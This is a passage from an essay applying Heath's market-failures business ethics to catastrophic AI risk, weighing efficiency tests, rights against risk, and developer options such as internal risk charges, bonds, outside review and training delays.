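| Number of firms | Hundreds, many of them state-owned | A handful at the frontier |
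| Substitutes | Few in 1980, many more now | Often an older or better-guarded model |
| Time for the law to respond | Almost 50 years since Exxon's scientists first warned its managers | A few years |
| Public statements about risk | ExxonMobil spread doubt for years | Several developers warn of catastrophe |

The most useful difference for an AI developer is that its risk does not rise in step with its sales. Burning oil always produces carbon dioxide, which is expensive to capture. A developer can guard a model against theft, or refuse to help people make pathogens, while serving just as many customers. Minimizing the externality of AI is therefore more like repairing a leaking well than selling less oil. The claim that rivals would fill the gap is also weaker against safeguards, because a developer can add them without withdrawing its product.

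Agreement should be easier among AI developers because there are few of them. A limit on oil production would work well only if hundreds of producers accepted it, including governments that depend on oil revenue. A limit on dangerous AI models could begin with about five companies. But AI models differ in capability, whereas oil is the same whoever sells it. If a developer held back its best model, rivals might take months to match it. That would make its restraint more effective than an oil producer's, but also worse for its customers.

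A carbon price also avoids the two main problems with taxing catastrophic AI risk. Officials can calculate emissions from the fuel a company sells, and they can raise the price if it proves too low. An AI developer therefore has less reason than an oil company to expect officials to correct a low charge later.

Disclosure also matters more for AI than for fossil fuels. Independent scientists could measure the climate and build models as good as Exxon's, so they could contradict the company with their own evidence. Outsiders who want to check an AI developer's claims depend much more on what the developer lets them see.

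AI developers have a better record than ExxonMobil in one respect, because several of their leaders have said publicly that the technology could cause a catastrophe. Those leaders can't later claim that nobody could have foreseen the harm. But a company can give such warnings without changing anything else it does. ExxonMobil now speaks openly about the risks of climate change and describes itself as "committed to being part of the solution". Critics still judge it by its lobbying and investments, and they should judge AI developers the same way.

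Both cases show why a company should not leave the problem to future legislation. In 1977, Exxon's scientists warned its managers that global warming could be catastrophic, and 49 years later carbon prices cover less than a third of emissions. If AI legislation took as long, developers would train powerful models without it until the 2070s.

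## Harms and rights that an efficiency standard leaves out

A developer could install every safeguard worth its cost, disclose its test results and support good laws, and still leave strangers in some danger. It would have met Heath's duty to minimize externalities, but the strangers might still feel wronged because nobody asked them to accept the remaining danger or paid them for it. Heath doesn't base his rules on rights or fairness, as a review of his 2014 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews noted. He objects to a factory poisoning a stranger's well because it wastes resources, though the stranger's own complaint would probably be that the factory poisoned her.

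### A release that passes the test

Suppose a developer has installed every worthwhile safeguard, and releasing its model still carries the expected harm of the worked case, $12 billion from a 0.1 percent chance of a million deaths. That is $1.50 for each of the world's 8 billion people, each of whom faces a 1-in-8-million chance of dying. The release also brings $58 billion in benefits to 2 billion customers and $2 billion in profit to the developer, but nothing to the other 6 billion people.

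| Group | Benefit | Expected harm | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | $2 billion | Close to zero | $2 billion |
| 2 billion customers | $58 billion | $3 billion | $55 billion |
| 6 billion other people | 0 | $9 billion | −$9 billion |
| Everyone | $60 billion | $12 billion | $48 billion |

The release isn't a Pareto improvement, because it leaves 6 billion people worse off in expectation. It does pass the Kaldor–Hicks test, which requires only that the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never do. The developer and its customers together gain $57 billion, so they could pay the others $9 billion and still be $48 billion ahead. If they did pay, the release would become a Pareto improvement, at least when judged before anyone knows the outcome. The developer couldn't pay $9 billion out of a $2 billion profit, so it would have to charge its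 customers more.

A favourable verdict on frontier AI would almost always rest on Kaldor–Hicks, because hardly any release leaves everyone at least as well off as before. Heath would rather rely on Pareto. *Against Paretianism* (Young 2021) quotes Heath's reply to Moriarty that each exchange is "Pareto-improving for the transacting parties", but the 6 billion people in the example are not transacting parties.

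Young proposes judging firms by wealth creation instead, with a strong presumption against tactics that take more wealth than they create. This works well for ordinary competition, but it wouldn't help the 6 billion. Young tentatively measures wealth by the Kaldor–Hicks standard, by which the developer creates $48 billion and keeps $2 billion.

By relying on Kaldor–Hicks, Heath loses one of his main reasons for preferring efficiency to equality. Endörfer and Larue quote his claim that efficiency arguments appeal to "win–win transformations" and so don't necessarily create an "oppositional constituency". The release, however, could create an opposition of 6 billion people.

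Heath can partly answer with his reciprocity argument for a carbon price, since this developer and its customers also take more from others than they pay for. A tax equal to the expected harm would correct the price even if the US Treasury spent all the revenue in the United States. But a farmer in Kenya would then still bear her share of the risk without compensation.

### What the Kaldor–Hicks test leaves undecided

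In a critique of the economic analysis of law, Glick and Lozada observe that scholars who judge legal rules by their efficiency mostly use the Kaldor–Hicks test, because court cases always have a loser. But the test has two weaknesses that matter for AI.

An efficiency standard measures losses by what people would pay or accept, and poor people can pay less for safety. Suppose Americans value a statistical life at $12 million and people in a poor country value one at $500,000. A safeguard that prevents one expected death in America is then worth $12 million, while one that prevents 20 expected deaths in the poor country is worth $10 million. If the two cost the same and the developer can install only one, the standard favours preventing the one American death. An analyst can avoid this by valuing every life equally, as the release example does, but the reason to do so is fairness, not efficiency.

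The efficient result can also depend on who has the right to decide. People often demand more money to give up safety than they would pay to gain it. Suppose a release is worth $16 billion to the developer and its customers, and each of 8 billion people would pay $1 to stop it but would want $3 to allow it. If the developer has a right to release the model, the public would offer at most $8 billion to prevent the release, which isn't enough. If the public has a right to be free of the risk, the developer and its customers would have to offer $24 billion, which is more than the release is worth to them. The release goes ahead only in the first case, but both results are efficient. So when the public disputes the developer's right to release the model, the developer can't use efficiency to show that it has that right.

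Something other than efficiency therefore has to settle who has the right. Cohen and Peterson (2019), in *The Implicit Morality of the Market and Joseph Heath's Market Failures Approach*, argue that markets are valuable for their consequences, particularly for satisfying people's preferences. If so, efficiency is one moral consideration to weigh against others. Cohen and Peterson also warn that a business ethics confined to efficiency encourages people to treat every social problem as an economic one. They are right that a $48 billion gain doesn't settle the question, but it is hard to weigh that gain against the missing consent of 6 billion people without an account of why consent matters.

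### Ann, Bob and the welfare state

Endörfer and Larue argue that Heath's theory permits severe harm even in a perfect market. In the full version of their apple example, Ann, who grows red apples, has no savings and starves to death when the fashion changes, while Bob, who grows blue apples, gets richer. The example assumes that the change leaves consumers as a whole no better off. The situation was Pareto-efficient before the change and still is afterwards, because nobody could help Ann without taking something from Bob. No market has failed, so Heath's rules don't forbid anything that happened, even though no gain in efficiency makes up for Ann's death.

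Heath's general reply is that the benefits of competition as a whole outweigh the harm to the losers. Endörfer and Larue answer that Ann's ruin produced no such benefits. But Heath can still defend the practice of letting prices move freely, because it benefits consumers over many years even if this price change benefited only Bob. That is a good reason to let Ann lose her business, but it doesn't justify letting her starve.

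Heath would rely on the state to feed Ann. In his view, firms should look after efficiency, while the state corrects market failures and promotes equality. He cites the second welfare theorem, which shows that, under ideal conditions, a competitive market can reach any efficient distribution if the government first redistributes people's assets. The government can therefore give Ann money without fixing the price of apples. Heath thinks this wastes less than asking firms to charge fair prices, because those prices would no longer reflect scarcity. He accepts that capitalism can be called just only within a welfare state. Endörfer and Larue object that taxes to support Ann might take more from Bob than he gained from the market, so the market and the welfare state together might not benefit everyone.

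In *Justice Failure*, Singer (2016) accepts Heath's rules but thinks they are incomplete, because firms can leave equality to the state only if the state takes care of it. Singer calls it a justice failure when the state doesn't take possible steps towards more equal and just outcomes. In Singer's view, just as firms should not profit from market failures, they should not profit from justice failures, and ideally they should help to repair them.

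This objection is especially strong for catastrophic AI risk. If AI puts an American translator out of work, Congress can tax the companies and customers who gained and pay her benefits. No government can tax everyone who gains from a frontier model and compensate everyone it endangers. Kenya, for example, can't tax a Californian developer's profits from customers in Europe. Heath's division of labour therefore relies on an institution that doesn't exist to protect a Kenyan farmer whom the model endangers.

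Blunden tries to combine the two theories by sorting Singer's duties according to their effect on efficiency. Some duties, such as not lobbying for subsidies, are justified by both efficiency and equality. Others promote equality without reducing efficiency, and Blunden would add these to Heath's list. Blunden leaves out duties that would reduce efficiency, such as paying wages above the market rate, but accepts that a democratic society might choose to sacrifice some efficiency for equality.

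On Blunden's combined theory, a developer choosing between two safeguards that cost the same and prevent the same expected harm in dollars should install the one that mainly protects people who gain nothing from AI. But if a safeguard cost $30 million and prevented $20 million of harm, the theory would not require it, even if everyone it protected was poor and had no use for AI. The appeal to democracy is also weaker for AI risks than for a national minimum wage, because no electorate includes everyone at risk.

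### Severe burdens on third parties

Endörfer and Larue would revise the approach to treat externalities as wrong because they make third parties worse off "without compensation and without their consent", rather than because they are wasteful. They draw on T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), in which an act is permissible only if people could justify it to each person it affects. A total gain of $48 billion therefore doesn't by itself justify the harm to the farmer. The developer has to show that the farmer gains something too, or that her burden is so small that she would be unreasonable to object.

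Endörfer and Larue's amended theory therefore forbids firms to exploit market failures that foreseeably place severe and unjustifiable burdens on third parties, or to shut people out of the market through discrimination. The first rule, as worded, doesn't protect Ann, because Endörfer and Larue insist that no market failure caused her ruin. It doesn't protect the translator either, if she loses her income only through a change in prices. Catastrophic AI risk is an externality, so the rule applies to it.

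Whether the release breaches that limit depends on when we assess the burden. Endörfer and Larue note a dispute about whether the consent that matters is consent before or after the event, and they leave it open. Before the event, the farmer bears a 1-in-8-million chance of death, roughly the risk of a 50-kilometre car journey in Britain, which she could hardly call severe. After a catastrophe, a million people would have died so that others could have a useful product, and the convenience to customers could not justify that to any of the victims.

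But judging only by the outcome would rule out too much. Suppose a vaccine saves one child in a thousand and kills one in a million. The family of a child it kills suffers a terrible loss, but the vaccine was still justifiable to every child beforehand because it made each one safer. It makes more sense to judge the release beforehand too. Even then, the farmer's position is worse than the children's, because she bears the risk without any of the benefit.

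Her objection is much stronger when all releases are considered together. After 500 releases like this one, her risk would be about 1 in 16,000. The superforecasters' median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 amounts to a risk of about 1 in 260 for anyone alive at the time. Someone who gains nothing from AI could reasonably refuse that risk. Endörfer and Larue also hold firms responsible for contributing indirectly to a market failure, so a developer can't defend itself by saying its own share of the danger is small.

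On a Kaldor–Hicks reading of Heath's original duty, large enough benefits to customers can outweigh any finite risk to other people. The amendment rules this out unless the people at risk share in the benefits or face only a small burden. Its verdict still depends on the disputed probabilities, because the farmer would have little ground for complaint if the chance of extinction were one in a billion.

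The amendment also gives less protection than Heath's duty when a harm is small but affects many people. Suppose a model sends nuisance messages that cost 500 million people 2 cents each in wasted time, and a $1 million filter would stop them. Heath's duty requires the filter because it prevents $10 million of harm, but the amendment doesn't because nobody bears a severe burden.

### A right not to be put at risk

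One could object more directly to the release that people have a right not to be exposed to a risk of death without their consent. Such a right limits what others may do to a person even when the total benefit is large. Chapman (2019), in *Moral Consensus, Rights and Efficiency in the Economic Analysis of Law*, recalls Amartya Sen's proof that individual rights can conflict with the Pareto principle, which favors changes that everyone involved would gain from, and suggests that the conflict extends to Kaldor–Hicks.

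Sen's 1970 example involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. A prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let a lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each decides what he himself reads, the lewd man reads the book and the prude doesn't, even though both would prefer that the prude read it instead. Respecting their rights therefore produces an inefficient result.

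The well-known difficulty with a right against risk is that almost everything people do endangers someone. A driver might hit a pedestrian, and a gas cooker might explode and damage the flat next door. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how improbable a harm must be before imposing the risk no longer violates anyone's rights, and he found no natural threshold. Requiring consent doesn't solve the problem, because any one of 8 billion people could then veto the release of an AI model, even one that would save millions of lives.

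A more workable version of the right depends on how people share risks and benefits. The legal scholar George Fletcher argued in 1972 that drivers impose similar risks on one another, so none has a special complaint about the ordinary danger of traffic. A homeowner under a flight path imposes no comparable risk on the airline, so Fletcher thought the airline should pay if a plane crashes into the house. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2003) holds that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that this right is overridden if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. The Kenyan farmer may well benefit from a system that permits cars and vaccines, but she doesn't benefit from the release in the example, and she exposes the developer to no similar danger.

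A developer might also be justified in taking a risk and still owe something to the people it endangered. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a captain kept his steamship tied to a dock during a violent storm, and the ship did $500 of damage to the dock. The Supreme Court of Minnesota agreed that he had acted prudently but still made the ship's owner pay. The captain's decision would pass the Kaldor–Hicks test, since the ship was worth far more than the damage, but that test does not require the compensation the court ordered.

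The shipowner could afford to pay afterwards, but no developer could pay for a million deaths, so a developer that wants to rely on this argument would have to compensate people in advance. Delivering $1.50 to each of 6 billion people might cost more than the payments are worth, but the developer and its customers could pay for something that benefits all those people, such as better detection of new diseases. This would meet the objection about compensation without giving every individual a veto, though it would not amount to consent.

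### Where the accounts differ about frontier AI

The table compares Heath's duty on its Kaldor–Hicks reading, the amended duty with burdens judged beforehand, and a right that gives way only when risks and benefits are shared fairly.

| Case | Heath's duty | Amended duty | Right against unfair risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer omits a cheap safeguard against mass death | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
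| It installs all worthwhile safeguards, but the remaining risk also falls on people who gain nothing | Permitted | Hard to condemn once, but wrong as part of a long series | Wrong without compensation |
| The same release also brings everyone vaccines worth more than the risk | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| It omits a cheap filter against nuisance messages | Wrong | Permitted | Probably a minor wrong |
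| Its product lowers the price of translation and a translator loses her income | Permitted | Permitted as worded | Permitted |

The agreement about cheap safeguards doesn't depend on adding up small benefits across billions of people. The $100 million safeguard from the worked case prevents $1.2 billion of expected harm, or 15 cents for each person in the world. If the 2 billion customers paid for it, it would cost them 5 cents each. The farmer's expected loss without the safeguard is therefore larger than what each customer would pay for it, so the developer could give her no good reason for leaving it out.

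The accounts differ most about the risk that remains after a developer has taken every worthwhile precaution. Under Heath's duty, the developer may still release its model if the total benefits are large enough. Under the other two accounts, it also matters who receives those benefits. If a developer sells mainly to rich customers while endangering everyone, its releases become harder to justify as the risks add up.

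## What a developer should do about risk the law does not price

A developer that accepts Heath's duty has to decide which models to release, how much to spend on making them safer, and how to prove to outsiders that it has done so.

### A release decision

Suppose a developer expects to earn $3 billion from a release that would impose $12 billion of expected harm on other people, as in the worked case, and the law doesn't make the developer pay for any of that harm. The developer could spend $1 billion on a safety measure that cuts the chance of catastrophe from 0.1 to 0.01 percent, which would remove 90 percent of the expected harm.

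| Choice | Expected profit | Expected harm to others | Profit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without the measure | $3 billion | $12 billion | −$9 billion |
| Release with the measure | $2 billion | $1.2 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Do not release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A developer that had to pay for the harm would install the measure before releasing the model, because releasing it without the measure would result in a net loss of $9 billion.

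The last column excludes what customers gain beyond the price they pay. If they gained $20 billion, even releasing without the measure would do $11 billion more good than harm. Omitting the measure would still be wrong, because customers would gain just as much with it.

With the measure, the surplus of $0.8 billion belongs to the shareholders. The people at risk still bear $1.2 billion of expected harm, about 15 cents each, and most of them receive none of the profit. The surplus shows only that the developer could afford to compensate them. The developer could spend $1.2 billion on protecting them, as a right against unfair risk would require, and still make $0.8 billion.

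### The options

The developer has eight main options, and it can combine most of them.

| Option | What it corrects | What it costs | How it becomes a gesture | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal charge for risk | Release decisions that ignore harm to others | Some profitable releases | The charge is too low, or managers ignore it | The rate, and decisions it changed |
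| More safety spending | Safeguards that mostly benefit other people | Money and skilled staff | The company relabels work it had already planned | Independent tests before and after |
| Bond or extra insurance | Harm the company would not otherwise pay for | Premiums, or capital it can't use | The terms make a payout almost impossible | The amount, the terms and who holds the money |
| Binding outside review | Self-serving estimates and hidden findings | Time, and some risk of leaks | Reviewers can only advise | Whether reviewers can block a release and publish their reasons |
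| Conditional commitment | Fear of being careful alone | Little until rivals join | The conditions are impossible to meet | Which rivals must join, and who verifies it |
| Support for regulation | The same problem at every company | Political effort, then compliance | Lobbyists oppose in private what executives praise in public | Draft bills and lobbying records |
| Delay | Releases before safeguards are ready | Lost profit and later benefits for customers | The model was late anyway | What the company must finish before it resumes |
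| Exit | The company's own share of the risk | All future profit | The company sells its model to a careless buyer | What happens to the model and the staff |

### Internal charges

A company that uses an internal charge adds a project's estimated harm to its costs before managers decide whether to approve it. In the release decision, a charge for the full harm would lead managers to install the measure. If the charge were set at 5 percent of the harm, it would come to $600 million without the measure and $60 million with it, and leaving the measure out would still look more profitable. Managers would install it once the charge exceeded about 9 percent of the harm.

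Even a crude charge can therefore justify a cheap safeguard, but justifying a more expensive one requires a more accurate charge. If spending another $400 million would halve the remaining $1.2 billion of harm, managers would spend it only if the charge covered at least two-thirds of the harm.

Many companies already do something similar for carbon dioxide. Semafor's *More companies put their own price on carbon emissions* (2025) counts 1,753 companies that report an internal carbon price, though many set it too low to meet international climate goals. Often it is a "shadow price", which guides investment decisions but which nobody pays. Practitioners told the business association WBCSD that colleagues often see a shadow price as "not real money". Changemakr's *Microsoft, Autodesk and SwissRe among companies with highest internal carbon fees* reports that fewer than 600 companies said they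 charged an actual fee in 2024. Microsoft charges $100 a ton for business travel and $15 for other emissions.

The evidence on whether internal carbon prices reduce emissions is mixed. *Integrating Climate Into Corporate Finance* (Lyu, Xin and colleagues, 2026) compares 697 listed companies that adopted an internal carbon price with others that didn't. Adopters' emissions grew more slowly afterwards but did not fall overall. Their profitability fell slightly, which suggests that the price changed some decisions. *Is internal carbon pricing an agent of change in the green transition?* reports large cuts in emissions, but from a sample of only 57 companies.

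Companies also have wide freedom to choose the price. Lyu and colleagues report that Volkswagen used about $500 a ton, but only for new cars sold in Europe, while Ford used about $32. According to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Internal Carbon Pricing*, companies that merely disclosed a price were no more likely to reduce their emissions per dollar of revenue, but those that said they were building the price into their business targets were.

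An AI developer should therefore make the charge part of its rules for approving releases. It could also publish how it uses the charge and how high it is, as an international disclosure standard requires companies to do for their carbon prices. For AI, the most important figure to publish is the probability of catastrophe. Because a team that wants to release a model can reduce its charge by arguing for a lower probability, people whose pay doesn't depend on the release should choose that probability.

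### Safety spending, bonds and outside review

Safety spending is hard to judge from a developer's announcements. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and related work, with more than 100 other employees to follow. The company also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. These figures measure effort, and one serious flaw may matter more than thousands of trivial ones. An outsider would learn more from a test of whether an independent team could still steal a model.

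A bond is money that a company deposits with an independent trustee and loses under agreed conditions. A bond paid out only after a catastrophe would cover very little of the harm, so it would be more useful for the developer to lose the bond if inspectors found that it had broken a specific promise. In the release decision example, the developer saves $1 billion by leaving out the measure. If inspectors had an even chance of noticing the omission, a bond of more than $2 billion would make cheating unprofitable. If the developer could earn 5 percent a year more by investing the $2 billion in its business, the bond would cost it $100 million a year. Extra insurance could cover smaller accidents, but insurers don't sell enough to cover a catastrophe.

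Outside reviewers could inspect the safeguards and check the probability used to set an internal charge. Dario Amodei proposed in a second essay on pacing AI, published on 30 November, that the law give independent experts the same access as employees. A developer can offer this access now, but access alone doesn't let reviewers stop a release. The developer could also agree in advance not to release a model while the reviewers object, and to let them publish their reasons without its permission.

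### Acting with rivals

A developer that is afraid to be careful alone can make a conditional commitment. Suppose each firm in the earlier two-firm game can promise to be careful if the other makes the same promise. A firm that promises earns 5 if its rival also promises and 4 if it doesn't, instead of the 1 it would earn by being careful alone. Neither firm can gain by refusing. But either could still break its promise, so both need inspections or bonds.

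Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the developers' September proposals for a slower pace depended on cooperation and, to some extent, regulation. Such a proposal becomes a conditional commitment only when a company states what it will do and which rivals have to join. "We will install this measure when three of our four largest rivals do" is a useful promise, but it would be worthless if it required every developer in the world to join. If a company can afford the measure alone, as in the release decision, it shouldn't wait for its rivals.

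Regulation could bind companies that refuse to make voluntary commitments. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Amodei's second essay called for mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and government power to block training or releases. He also wanted companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", because large developers can absorb its fixed costs more easily than small ones.

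UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a Chinese version of the same article, reports that Amodei would apply the rules only to companies at or near the frontier but did not say where to draw the line. Until he does, it is hard to tell how far Sacks is right. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws. But in October, critics attacked a leaked draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress, and one of its leading lobbyists promised to revise the draft's treatment of state laws. Outsiders should judge the company's support by the bills it promotes as well as its essays.

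### Delay and exit

A delay reduces risk only if the developer uses the time to make the model safer or to learn more about it. Suppose the measure in the release decision takes six months to build, and during that time the developer loses $500 million in profit and its customers lose $3 billion in benefits. Adding the measure's $1 billion cost brings the total to $4.5 billion, which is worth paying to prevent $10.8 billion of harm. If the developer waited another six months once the measure was ready, without improving anything, it and its customers would bear further losses with no reduction in risk.

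Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay the main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. These steps go further than the summer's pauses because, according to Amodei, no incident prompted them. But UA.News reports that smaller-scale research continues and will make up for part of the lost time. To show that the delay is more than a gesture, Anthropic should say which safeguards must work before training starts and let reviewers confirm that they do.

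The delay did not frighten investors. Anthropic's shares rose 16 percent that day, according to UA.News, though a broker also recommended them and they joined a major stock index. The rise is weak evidence of how investors would react to a much longer delay.

Some releases should not go ahead. If the measure didn't exist and customers gained only $5 billion, the release would do $4 billion more harm than good. A developer should leave the frontier only if it expects everything it could build there to do more harm than good. Ya Libnan reports that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models. A company could do that and keep selling its existing models, which would preserve much of its income for a while. The effect of leaving would depend on whether rivals hired the company's staff and took over its work.

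### Who may set the acceptable level of risk

The business ethicist Wayne Norman suggested in 2011 that companies treat much of business ethics as self-regulation. Scholars usually justify duties beyond the law with concepts very different from those regulators use to set legal requirements. Norman would use the regulators' concepts for both. A developer could ask what rule a competent regulator would write for the whole industry, and then follow it. This helps separate duties from charity, because a good regulator would require the $1 billion measure but not the sponsorship of a museum.

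A regulator also has to decide how much risk may remain, normally with a legislature's authority, which a company that regulates itself does not have. Bennett (2022), in *Managerial Discretion, Market Failure and Democracy*, argues that managers who follow Heath have much more discretion than the theory seems to allow.

Companies often don't know which choice is efficient, because market failures can offset each other. Heath replies that they should assume the usual case rather than the rare exception, and that pollution and price fixing are almost always bad. Bennett answers that oil cartels are not an obscure exception, and that they reduced emissions by raising prices.

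Another reason is that several outcomes can be efficient but benefit different people. Suppose a company with market power sells fizzy drinks. Customers who regret drinking so much would be better off with a high price, while others would prefer a low one. The manager can't use efficiency to decide whom to favour. An AI developer faces a similar choice between a patient who wants a new model soon and a farmer who would rather wait until it is safer.

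Milton Friedman objected that managers who pursue social goals act as unelected civil servants. Bennett shares this concern but thinks managers can reduce the problem by seeking democratic guidance. They should follow the spirit of the law where it is clear. Legislatures rarely address the details of one company's conduct, so managers should also listen to public debate, especially to campaign groups.

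Bennett's main example is a vaccine against pneumonia, which was then the largest cause of death among children under five. Only Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline made it. Heath's theory doesn't settle whether they should have spent their unusually high profits on research or on lower prices, or which customers should have paid less. The poorest countries could already buy the vaccine at a discount. Jordan was too rich to qualify, but it couldn't afford the vaccine for all the children it wanted to vaccinate, who included Syrian refugees.

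In 2015, Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, began campaigning publicly for lower prices. The companies eventually agreed to let humanitarian organizations buy the vaccine at the lowest global price wherever they worked. The charity wants further concessions, and Bennett admits that the companies gave in to pressure rather than welcoming guidance.

The case is encouraging for AI because the charity argued on behalf of people who had no vote in the companies' home countries. But the charity could name the price it wanted, whereas campaigners can't judge an AI developer's remaining risk without information that only the developer has. Before a release, the developer should therefore publish its estimate of the risk, the safeguards it rejected and what they would have cost. It should not fund the groups whose advice it seeks. Public debate could then influence whether to accept the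 remaining $1.2 billion of expected harm, though the developer should install the $1 billion measure regardless of that debate.

### Whether managers or shareholders hold the duty

Heath assigns the duties to managers as professionals, like doctors and lawyers. But nobody needs a licence to run a company, and no professional body can strike off a manager for profiting from pollution. The duty may instead belong to shareholders. Society lets them seek profit because competition benefits others, so they have no permission to profit from market failures. Managers inherit the same limit because they act on shareholders' behalf.

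This reading gives a better answer to shareholders who complain that the safety measure costs them $1 billion. On this reading, shareholders have the duty too, so managers are spending the money on the shareholders' own obligation. If only managers had the duty, shareholders could object that managers were paying for their own principles with other people's money.

Shareholders would also act wrongly if they replaced a chief executive for installing the measure. This now concerns many more people because, according to UA.News, Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion. Someone with ten shares can't inspect a model's safeguards and can do little more than vote for outside review. A large fund can question the directors and vote against those who resist. Managers know the most and make the decision, so even if every shareholder told them to release the model without the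 measure, they should refuse.
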